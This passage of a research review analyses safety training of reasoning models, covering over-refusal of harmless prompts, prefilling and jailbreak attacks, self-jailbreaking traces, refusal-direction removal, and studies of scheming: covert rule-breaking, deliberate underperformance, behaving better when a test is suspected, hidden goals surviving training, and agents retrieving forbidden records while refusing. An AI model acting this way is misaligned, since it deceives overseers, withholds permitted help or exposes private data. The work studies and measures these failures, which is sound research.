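The threshold changes a lot in every row, but discrimination changes too. If ThinkSafe had only lowered Qwen3-8B's threshold until over-refusal reached 44.6%, harmful compliance would have fallen to about 38%. The lower threshold accounts for about 49 of the 56 percentage points by which harmful compliance fell, and better discrimination accounts for the other 7. For RAPO on Olmo, about 31 points come from the threshold and 22 from discrimination. STAR-1 made GPT-OSS-20B far more permissive and also worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. A higher threshold alone would have raised its harmful compliance to about 61%, but it rose to 72%.

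The researchers are right about the main effect but somewhat too pessimistic about the best cases, because a method can improve discrimination and still fail their test, which requires both error rates to fall.

Our confidence in these gains depends on the assumption that suspicion scores are equally spread out for harmful and harmless prompts. If the harmful prompts' scores were about 12% less spread out, a change of threshold alone would explain the whole ThinkSafe result. That is quite possible, since 80% of the harmful prompts came from a single collection. A change of threshold alone would explain RAPO's result on Olmo only if the harmful prompts' scores were about half as spread out as the harmless ones, which seems much less likely.

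Comparing models that refuse harmless prompts equally often avoids the assumption. Qwen3-8B refused about 45% of harmless prompts whether it was trained with ThinkSafe, STAR-1 or STAIR. But it refused 69% of harmful prompts after ThinkSafe, 59% after STAR-1 and only 46% after STAIR. The STAIR version was therefore almost as likely to refuse a harmless prompt as a harmful one.

Phi-4-Reasoning did worse than chance with each of the three inference-time defenses, refusing more of the harmless prompts (70% to 72%) than of the harmful ones (67% to 68%). The prompts help explain this. Most of the harmful ones were disguised to look acceptable, and many of the harmless ones contained alarming words, so a model that reacted to appearances would get both wrong. This is also why every d′ in the table is so low.

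### RAPO's claims and an independent test

*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as a way to make safety reasoning generalize. It argues that a model needs more safety reasoning when an attack is more complex. It models a prompt as a mix of one harmful concept and k harmless ones and proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of safety judgments in the reasoning trace must grow at least in proportion to k for the model to refuse.

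They also measured how much of Qwen3-1.7B's traces dealt with safety. On the most complex attacks, the share was 24.8% when the model refused and 6.4% when the attack succeeded. This fits the theory, but the correlation doesn't show that more safety reasoning causes refusals, because a model that is already going to refuse will write more about safety.

RAPO first trains a model to begin its trace with a safety analysis. In reinforcement learning, the model then earns

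A = R(trace) + G(answer)

R is 1 if the analysis suits the request, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it isn't about safety. G is 1 if the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise. Because RAPO penalizes refusing harmless requests, it should cause less over-refusal than training on refusals alone.

In the developers' own tests, RAPO cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance on WildJailbreak from 62.3% to 7.4%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. WildJailbreak is close to the training distribution, because 300 of the training prompts came from the same project. SorryBench's attacks test generalization better, and harmful compliance on them fell from 16.6% to 2.7%.

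When Ri and colleagues retrained the same model, Qwen3-8B, with RAPO, harmful compliance fell from 86.9% to 34.7% and over-refusal rose from 6.0% to 35.0%. Discrimination (d′) rose from 0.43 to 0.78 in this independent test, and from about 2.1 to 2.8 when calculated from the developers' WildJailbreak and XSTest results. The threshold for refusing fell sharply in both, so the same things changed even though the independent result looks much worse. RAPO seems to have made the model somewhat better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and much more likely to refuse, and XSTest was too easy to reveal most of the increase in over-refusal.

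In the independent test, RAPO worsened both harmful compliance and over-refusal in two other models, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-Reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance rose from 26.5% to 44.0% and its over-refusal from 44.9% to 67.5%. However, the researchers had to adapt RAPO's training format for only these two models, and they ran 3 rounds of reinforcement learning where Wei and colleagues had used 10. The failures may be due more to the adaptation than to the method.

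The developers' own comparisons also show that ranking methods by harmful compliance alone can be misleading. On Qwen3-1.7B, RAPO had the lowest harmful compliance rate on WildJailbreak (15.8%), with 8.8% over-refusal on XSTest. A competing method that trains models to infer the user's intent had rates of 22.3% and 3.6%, respectively, but discriminated slightly better, with a d′ of about 2.6 compared with RAPO's 2.4.

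### Refusals learned from ten examples

A model can learn to refuse from very little data. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, on ten examples from each of three safety datasets and compared the results with those from training on the full datasets.

| Training data | Safe answers (average of three tests) | Over-refusal on XSTest |
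|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 0% |
| DirectRefusal, 10 examples | 89.3% | 48.2% |
| DirectRefusal, 1,000 examples | 99.5% | 50.2% |
| STAR-1, 10 examples | 98.2% | 69.8% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 98.4% | 50.8% |
| R1-ACT, 10 examples | 88.4% | 56.2% |
| R1-ACT, 959 examples | 98.4% | 18.8% |

Ten examples can't teach a model much about what is harmful, and Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. The over-refusal figures suggest that it also activates a cruder tendency to refuse. The researchers found that models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 answered harmless XSTest requests by relying heavily on fixed phrases from the training data, such as "I should not answer this question". Refusing this way takes little reasoning ability. Training on all of DirectRefusal raised the model's safety score to 99.5% but cut its average score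 on reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%.

The two R1-ACT rows show how much the training data matters. The ten examples were all harmful requests, so the model could learn to refuse every request. Xie and colleagues attribute the full dataset's lower over-refusal to examples with reasoning that assesses whether the instruction is harmful and can conclude that it isn't. If we count every safe answer as a refusal, d′ is about 1.0 after ten examples and 3.0 after the full dataset, compared with about 2.6 for the original model, after correcting for its having refused no harmless prompts. By this rough measure, ten examples made the model safer but worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while the full dataset improved both. The improvement may not extend to harder prompts, since R1-ACT lowered Qwen3-8B's d′ from 0.43 to 0.13 in tests by Ri and colleagues.

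*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined which part of a training answer causes over-refusal by training models from four families on refusal statements alone, explanations alone, or both. Models trained only on explanations answered substantially more of the harmless prompts that looked harmful, and compliance with harmful prompts stayed low overall. The stock refusal statement therefore seems to cause much of the over-refusal. Asking the other models to think step by step before answering did not close the gap.

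### Grading the content of the answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training grades the content of an answer rather than whether the model refused. Its reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. The model learns to choose between answering in full, giving only general information that stays within the rules, and declining with an explanation and alternatives. OpenAI also changed the test in its wrongdoing policy from whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms but not in usable detail.

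Yuan and colleagues tested this with two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Both reasoned over the safety specification, so the experiment tests the effect of changing the goal but not the effect of reasoning. The safe-completion version was safer on *dual-use* requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe and 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

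The remaining failures were also less serious. On biology prompts that could lead to serious harm, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair showed a similar shift toward milder failures on OpenAI's general set of safety prompts.

The helpfulness gains are harder to interpret. On malicious requests, the safe-completion version scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale, where a bare refusal earns 1 point, a refusal with safety advice 2 and a refusal with useful alternatives 3. Much of the gain could therefore come from more helpful refusals of the same requests, which are useful to people with legitimate needs but aren't evidence of better discrimination. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later method, is designed to produce this kind of change by making the model's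 answers more explanatory and constructive while preserving its refusal boundary.

Partial answers also make refusal rates a poor basis for d′. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives unsafe answers to the other 10. After safe-completion training, it refuses 50, answers 42 with safe general information, and gives unsafe answers to 8. If H counts only refusals, it drops from 90% to 50% and d′ falls, even though the model now gives fewer unsafe answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth's analysis has this limitation because it counts clarifying questions and safe partial help as failures to refuse. For models trained this way, H should instead be the share of harmful requests for which the model gives no harmful help, and F the share of harmless requests for which it doesn't give the help requested.

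## Does the reasoning trace decide the answer?

Refusal rates can show that a model behaves differently after training in safety reasoning, but not that it refuses because of what it wrote in its trace. The model might lean towards refusing as soon as it has read the request, and then write a justification. In that case, training it to write better traces might not improve its judgment.

### Whether traces admit what influenced the answer

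*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what produced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a cue in the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. The same year, Lanham and colleagues shortened the traces of Claude models, paraphrased them and added mistakes to them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

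*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

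A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6%. The results differed most for the hint giving the professor's opinion, where Sonnet found acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases and the second method in 97.3%. A trace can mention the professor and still present the answer as the model's own conclusion, and researchers have to decide whether that counts as acknowledgment. The wording of the hints probably matters too, since DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them in 74.8% of cases, compared with 39% in an earlier study with less explicit hints.

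None of these questions were safety requests, and the test measures only whether a trace mentions what influenced the answer. A trace can omit an influence and still determine the answer, and a model can effectively decide before it writes a trace that covers every relevant consideration. For safety reasoning, it matters more whether a different trace would have changed the answer.

### Holding the trace fixed

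In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) tested whether the reasoning trace decides the answer in four open models. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five benchmarks and added 500 borderline ones for this experiment. They sampled five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. A judge that saw only the prompt and the answer scored compliance from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer).

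If the trace matters, answers that follow the same trace should agree with each other more than answers that follow different traces. For example, suppose two of the five traces always lead to full compliance and the other three always lead to refusal. The standard deviation is then 0.49 across all 25 scores but zero within each trace.

| Model | Average compliance score | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, answers to one trace |
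|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The first three are *distilled* models, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment. Once its trace was fixed, its answer was almost certain.

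The averages for the distilled models probably exaggerate the effect, because five answers per trace is a small sample. If one answer in 25 complies by chance, regardless of the trace, the standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196. The average standard deviation within a trace is only 0.08, because four of the five traces have no compliant answer. That is a 59% reduction with no influence from the trace, larger than the 38% to 49% reductions in the distilled models. GPT-OSS-20B's 93% reduction is too large to explain this way.

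Individual prompts provide much stronger evidence. For each model they examined further, Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts where the standard deviation was at least 0.43 over all answers but at most 0.03 within a trace. If each answer were an independent coin flip, the five answers within each of the five traces would all agree for only about one prompt in a million. A model starts every trace for a given prompt in the same internal state, so the difference in outcome must come from the text it writes in the trace.

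### Opposite outcomes from similar openings

To find where in the trace the outcome forms, the researchers sampled 32 of these divergent prompts for each of two models. They cut each trace after every sentence and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcomes gradually became more consistent along the trace. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they often became consistent after the first sentence.

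The researchers then made the Llama model start its trace with opening sentences from its own earlier traces. For one prompt, two openings that meant almost the same thing led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, over 15 attempts each. The same openings had broadly the same effects on the DeepSeek model based on Qwen. Both models were trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have learned the same associations between certain openings and refusal.

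In these cases the trace determines the answer, but not through any weighing of rules or harms, because it is a single sentence that only restates the request. Researchers who show that changing a trace changes the answer must therefore also show which part of the text made the difference.

GPT-OSS-20B is the only one of the four models with documented training in safety reasoning, and its gradual pattern looks more like deliberation. That training could explain the difference, but GPT-OSS-20B is also larger than the Llama model and learned through reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

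Refusal also seems harder to isolate in reasoning models. In ordinary chat models, researchers have disabled refusal by removing a single pattern from the model's internal activity, with little other damage. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a similar pattern from their four models, harmful compliance rose, but less reliably than in chat models, and scores on reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%.

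### Predicting the outcome from the first token

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* reaches a nearly opposite conclusion, although its four main models include two of the same ones, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Ri and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's internal activity at the first token of the trace whether the final answer would be a refusal.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen case that ended in refusal than to one that ended in compliance, so guessing would give 0.5. A probe given only the first word of the trace did little better than guessing. The predictive signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, before the models had generated any text.

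The researchers next measured how much the outcome could still vary once part of the trace was in place. They sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. If q is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, then

continuation variance = average over traces of 4q(1 − q)

If all eight answers are refusals, or none are, the value is 0. An even split gives 1, and a seven-to-one split gives 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. If every answer were a coin flip, the expected value would be 0.875. When the trace was cut at 20%, the average was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further at later cuts.

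An average of 0.2 could still include some undecided cases. Slightly under half of the shortened traces may have produced one answer that differed from the rest, or a fifth may have produced evenly split answers and the others unanimous ones.

Ri and colleagues also checked whether apparent changes of stance within a trace affected the final answer. They sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three leading models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces contained at least one change of stance. For each change, they sampled 100 final answers from the point just before it and 100 from the point just after.

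Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the changes in stance had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals. About three-quarters of all changes came when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. Changes that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the answers toward the new stance.

Some changes of stance may have had modest effects that didn't reach significance, since 100 answers on each side aren't enough to reliably detect a shift from 50% to 60%. The labels were also uncertain, because all three labeling models agreed on only 64% of sentences. But neither problem explains why so many changes of stance came when the outcome was already nearly certain. In those cases, the model wrote as if it were reconsidering, but its answer hardly varied.

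### Why both results can be true

| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Ri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Harmful and borderline requests, with sentence-level tests only where traces led to opposite outcomes | Disguised harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, with no selection for divergent traces |
| Main intervention | Fix a whole trace and sample several answers | Cut a trace partway and sample several answers |
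| Result | Different traces can produce opposite answers | Internal activity at the first token predicts most answers, and few later changes of stance affect them |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for prompts where the trace made a difference, whereas Ri and colleagues averaged over all of theirs. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' full set, GPT-OSS-20B's average standard deviation was 0.045, which is what we would see if 9% of prompts split evenly between refusal and full compliance and each of the others always had the same outcome. The equivalent figure for Qwen3-8B is 21%. So for most prompts, these two models reached the same outcome whichever trace they wrote, as Ri and colleagues' results would suggest.

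An outcome can also be predictable without being fixed in advance. A teacher can predict which students will solve a multiplication problem, but the students still have to do the multiplication. Similarly, the probe might detect how alarming a request looks to the model, and that could affect the trace, which could then affect the answer. To show that the trace adds nothing, researchers would have to change it and find that the answer stays the same. Ri and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which probes could often predict the answers to easy reasoning problems from the earliest tokens, but did much worse on hard problems. Many safety requests may be easy too, with little for the model to work out.

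Low continuation variance doesn't settle the matter either, because it fits both a decision made before the trace and one made in its first fifth. Let q̄ be the average of q over the eight traces for a prompt. The total variation in outcomes then has two parts:

4q̄(1 − q̄) = continuation variance + 4Var(q)

The last term measures how much the outcome differs from one trace to another. Suppose four of the eight traces lead only to refusals and the other four only to compliance. Continuation variance is then 0, but q̄ is 0.5 and the total is 1, so all of the variation comes from which trace the model wrote. The prompts where one opening sentence decided the outcome would show this pattern. Reporting Var(q) alongside continuation variance would show how common such prompts are.

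It is also unclear what happens after the cut. If the model must answer immediately, low variance means only that answers from the same partial trace agree. More thinking could still change them. In a separate test that required immediate answers after the cut, refusal rates shifted as the models were allowed to finish more of their trace, so later thinking must have changed some outcomes.

The studies suggest that these models usually begin the trace leaning strongly toward one outcome and seldom switch. For a minority of requests, the outcome depends on what the model happens to write, often near the beginning. GPT-OSS-20B may deliberate somewhat more than the others. About 28% of its changes of stance had a significant effect on the answer, compared with 8% for Qwen3-8B, based on the average counts in the second study.

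### When the trace and the answer disagree

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning trace and answer conflict. Their Deceptive Safety Alignment Rate (DSAR) is the share of harmful requests for which either the trace or the answer is safe, but not both.

A trace counts as safe if it passes either of two checks. One judge looks for a sentence that identifies the harmful aim and refuses, stops or redirects because of it. A guard model checks whether the whole trace is safe, and also labels the answer. The researchers tested on StrongREJECT and on 500 harmful requests from another collection, SafeChain, both with and without a *prefilling attack*, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the trace to steer the model towards compliance.

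| Model | StrongREJECT | SafeChain | StrongREJECT, with attack | SafeChain, with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 5.8% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 15.0% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma4-8B | 5.8% | 20.8% | 37.4% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23.6% | 22.4% | 28.8% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.2% | 20.2% | 25.6% | 22.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B was the most consistent model in every test. The two weakest models gave answers that conflicted with their traces on at least a fifth of the requests, even without an attack. The attack made conflicts more common in every case except the 14-billion-parameter model on StrongREJECT.

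The word "deceptive" suggests an intention to mislead, which this metric can't detect. The more common conflict was an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes some of the unsafe text, so this kind of conflict may just mean that the model recovered.

Such recoveries suggest that the answer doesn't always follow the trace. When the researchers attacked Gemma4-8B on StrongREJECT, the share of its traces with a sentence that recognized and acted on the harm fell from 89.1% to 52.1%, but the share of safe answers fell only from 99.4% to 97.4%. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B was easier to steer, and its share of safe answers fell from 99.4% to 87.9%. These results fit the earlier ones on opening sentences, which can change the answer but don't for most prompts.

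Zhou and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for harmful and harmless requests, and found that it differed more at the start of the answer than at the start of the trace. They suggest that this is because standard training rewards only safe answers. However, we would expect a larger difference by the start of the answer anyway, because the model has by then written a whole trace about the request. The result is compatible with the finding that a probe can predict refusals from the first token of the trace. Zhou and colleagues measured overall similarity, while a trained probe can pick out one small but consistent difference that hardly affects overall similarity.

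### Rewarding the trace as well as the answer

The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment (SARA), uses reinforcement learning to reward safe traces. For a harmful request, the reward is

R = ½ × (trace safety) × (1 − k/N) + ½ × (answer safety)

N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number before the first sentence that recognizes and acts on the harm. For a ten-sentence trace with k = 2, a trace safety score of 0.9 and an answer safety score of 1, the reward is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.86. If the trace never recognizes the harm but the answer still scores 1, the reward is 0.5.

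On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model under attack, SARA raised the share of traces that recognized and acted on the harm to 75.1%, compared with 57.8% for RECAP, a method that rewards only the answer. Trace and answer agreed in 85.3% of cases with SARA and 70.9% with RECAP.

SARA's answers were not consistently safer than RECAP's, although they should have been if safe answers depended heavily on safe traces. In the same test, 97.4% of SARA's answers were safe, compared with 99.4% of RECAP's. Against an attack on the model's safety reasoning that neither method had trained on, the figures were 52% for SARA and 50% for RECAP. With the 14-billion-parameter model, both methods scored 56% on that attack. SARA seems to have improved the models' traces more than it reduced harmful compliance. The improvement in the traces is itself somewhat uncertain, because the same judge identified harm-recognizing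 sentences in both training and testing.

SARA helped the smaller model answer harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the model scored 91.2 for helpfulness with SARA and 67.0 with RECAP. Since its answers to harmful requests stayed nearly as safe, the model seems to distinguish harmful from harmless requests better with SARA than with RECAP. The larger model didn't show the same benefit, scoring 96.8 with SARA and 99.6 with RECAP.

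### The refusal cliff

A model can also detect harm for most of its trace and still comply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to give each token in the traces of open reasoning models a refusal score. In models with weak safety training, the score rose and stayed about as high as in safer models, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. They call this drop a refusal cliff. In safer models, the score dropped little or not at all, and in some it rose at the end.

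Two interventions suggest that the drop in the refusal score affects the answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the score dropped less and the model refused more often. Harmful compliance also fell below 10% when they switched off only about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score most at the end of the trace.

It is less clear that these models were heading toward refusal until the last moment. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to everyday ones, so harm and refusal always appeared together. A high score in the middle of the trace may only mean that the model represents the request as harmful. The difference in training data also helps explain how a cliff can exist when the first token already predicts the outcome. Ri and colleagues trained their probe on the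 final outcomes of difficult prompts, so it could detect early signs of compliance even when the model recognized the harm.

The researchers then selected 700 of about 40,000 examples for their large drops and trained two small DeepSeek models on them. Harmful compliance on JailbreakBench, a set of direct harmful requests, fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Training on the full dataset reduced it to 2.5% and 1.0%.

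This is further evidence that the models already had the relevant knowledge. But the ten-example experiments described earlier showed how easily a small dataset can teach a model to refuse too much. The accompanying tests measured general knowledge and scientific reasoning, so they were unlikely to detect a lower threshold for refusing. Switching off attention heads might also lower that threshold.

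### Models that talk themselves into complying

Yong and Bach provide the clearest evidence that particular sentences in a trace can weaken a model's resistance to harmful requests. They use the term *self-jailbreaking* for traces in which a model reasons its way around its safety rules without any trick from the user, often by supplying an excuse for the request.

Models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT requests before they were trained to reason on harmless material, mostly mathematics, science and code. After that training, they gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of the requests, although the threshold for calling an answer harmful was low. GPT-5, acting as judge, found self-jailbreaking sentences in the reasoning traces for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers.

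The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in its trace. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the requests were safe, they correctly classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

To test what the excuses did, Yong and Bach took 102 self-jailbreaking traces from s1.1-7B, a model trained on about 1,000 science and puzzle problems. They stopped each trace at the sentence containing the excuse and regenerated that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving the earlier text unchanged. They then measured how the original and regenerated sentences changed two patterns in the model's internal activity, one linked to compliance and the other to the request's perceived harmfulness.

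| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Regenerated, without it | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuse clearly changed the model's internal state, but this comparison doesn't show how often replacing the excuse would have changed the final answer. A second experiment partly addresses this. When the researchers strengthened the model's perception of harm just after the excuse, the model refused more often, and stronger interventions produced more refusals. Together, the experiments support the explanation that the model complies because the excuse makes the request seem less harmful.

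The reasoning chain only partly explains the harmful answers. At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B's internal activity already indicated far more compliance than that of the model it was built from. Reasoning training had therefore made the model more inclined to comply from the start, and some of its excuses may result from that inclination. Between 40% and 80% of the harmful answers also came without any self-jailbreaking sentence.

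Yong and Bach largely solved the problem by adding as few as 50 safety reasoning examples from STAR-1 to the original training data. The retrained model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests and kept its scores on science and mathematics. Yet about 37% of its safe answers followed traces that still contained self-jailbreaking sentences that the model did not act on.

The researchers found that the retrained model complied less overall, which they think is why it could refuse even when its reasoning made excuses for complying. This looks more like a lower refusal threshold than better reasoning. The traces are also a poor guide to the answer, so someone who read only them would often expect the model to comply when it was about to refuse.

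### How far this applies to larger models

Most of the evidence on safety requests comes from open models with about 20 billion parameters or fewer. Ri and colleagues found a similar pattern in the internal activity of a 32-billion-parameter model, where outcomes were easiest to distinguish at the start and end of the trace. Yong and Bach also included models of that size, but ran their experiments on internal activity in a 7-billion-parameter model. These methods require access to a model's internal activity or control over its trace, which outside researchers rarely have for leading commercial models.

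Larger models' answers could depend more on their traces than these models' answers do. As described earlier, o1-preview and o1-mini resisted many attacks better when they thought longer. Several of the small models learned by copying a larger model's traces, which may have taught them to produce text that looks like deliberation without using it much to decide their answers. GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained directly in safety reasoning, reached its decisions more gradually, and its answers conflicted with its traces less often.

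Greater ability could instead make the trace less important to the answer. A model that can solve hard problems without written reasoning may be able to judge a difficult request before it starts writing its trace, and that judgment could still be sound.

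## Tests in which the model acts

When a model works as an agent, a safety test can record what it does as well as what it writes. Surface style is then less likely to inflate the score, because a polite refusal counts for little if the agent has already taken the harmful action, such as copying private records. Tests of agents also expose failures that a refusal rate can hide. A model may recognize that an act is harmful when asked, but never mention the harm while working, or mention it in its reasoning trace and go ahead anyway.

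Some training carries over from conversation to action. Training Claude on advice about users' ethical dilemmas, for example, made it behave better in the honeypots. The largest test of whether deliberative alignment also carries over comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

### Training against covert actions

*Scheming* means secretly pursuing goals that an AI system's developers did not intend. A model would try to hide its scheming. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) therefore counted *covert actions*, a broader and more visible category that includes secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

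The researchers wrote a specification about honesty and trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about it before acting. It prohibited covert actions and strategic deception. It also required the models to share their reasoning and intentions with the people they worked for, and to raise conflicts between their principles instead of resolving them in secret.

The models were trained on scenarios involving one kind of covert behavior and tested on many kinds, in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. Covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in both. Unlike most jailbreak tests, these tests required the model to act and varied the kind of misconduct, not just how it was disguised. At face value, the results are therefore stronger evidence of generalization than the jailbreak results.

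A low rate of covert actions has the same weakness as a low harmful compliance rate. An agent that stopped to consult a human whenever it had any doubt would also take few covert actions, but would leave a lot of ordinary work unfinished. The researchers were more concerned about another explanation for the result.

### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, or might be. After the anti-scheming training, this possibility came up more often in the models' traces. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently in ordinary use, and a test alone can't reveal the difference.

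To find out whether suspicion of being tested affected behavior, Schoen and colleagues edited the reasoning traces. Covert actions became more common when they removed statements about being tested and less common when they added them. The statements therefore influenced behavior, and the researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested caused part of the improvement.

A rough calculation shows how much awareness would be needed to explain all of it. Suppose that o3 never acts covertly once it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes a share *a* of the tests. The rate of covert actions on the remaining tests is then

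0.4% / (1 − a)

If o3 recognizes half of the tests, the rate on the others is 0.8%. If it recognizes 90%, the rate is 4%, still less than a third of the original 13.0%. The rate on the others would reach the original level only if o3 recognized about 97% of the tests. This assumes that the tests it recognizes are about as tempting as the rest. Much of the improvement therefore probably holds on tests o3 doesn't recognize, unless it recognized nearly every test. The traces can't rule that out, because a model may recognize a test without writing so. The researchers also warn that models' reasoning is moving away from standard English, which makes written signs of recognition harder to identify.

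The researchers also tested whether the anti-scheming training could remove a goal that a model already had. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then gave it the anti-scheming training. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, but further red teaming still produced misbehavior. A developer who ran only the standard tests could have concluded that the goal was gone.

Later training to improve the models' general capabilities did not bring covert actions back to their earlier level, but it made the models mention being tested more often. Leaving alignment tests out of the training data may therefore not stop models from recognizing tests, because they can get better at it just by becoming more capable.

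### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The anti-scheming tests measured what models did, but they weren't designed to compare those actions with the models' refusals. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) made this comparison for six models available in February 2026. The models worked as assistants in six fields, including finance, law and drug trials, with simulated tools that could retrieve sensitive records. Each field had seven scenarios with requests for forbidden data, most of which used some form of jailbreak, and two with requests for permitted data.

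The researchers varied the system prompt. One version was neutral, another reminded the model to check that each action was authorized, and a third encouraged it to use tools before answering. They also varied whether the user named the tool or only described the goal, to rule out that models failed only because the request named a forbidden tool. They analyzed 17,420 runs in total.

Fixed rules, not a judge, determined whether a tool call was forbidden. A run showed a gap between words and actions if the model attempted at least one forbidden call but its final answer refused and revealed no personal data. The table gives the results for the scenarios that requested forbidden data.

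| Model | No forbidden call: neutral prompt | No forbidden call: safety reminder | No forbidden call: tools encouraged | Refusal with forbidden call: neutral prompt | Refusal with forbidden call: safety reminder | Refusal with forbidden call: tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
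| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

The last three columns look small partly because models often didn't refuse at all. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79%) it had attempted a forbidden call. Claude had done so in 7% of its refusals. With the safety reminder, the shares ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. A test that scored only the final text would have counted all of these refusals as safe.

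Cartagena and Teixeira describe the models as refusing and acting "simultaneously", but their scoring doesn't establish this, because the final message they scored comes after all the tool calls. A model could retrieve the records, realize what they contained and decline to pass them on. This sequence is especially likely with the prompt that encouraged tool use, which told models to call tools before responding. The researchers argue that most of the cases with a safety reminder don't look like exploration, since 76% involved exactly one forbidden call. But we would also expect one call followed by a refusal from a model that looked first and judged afterwards. That model would still have failed by opening the records without permission, but it may have done so because it didn't think early enough, not because it disregarded its own refusal.

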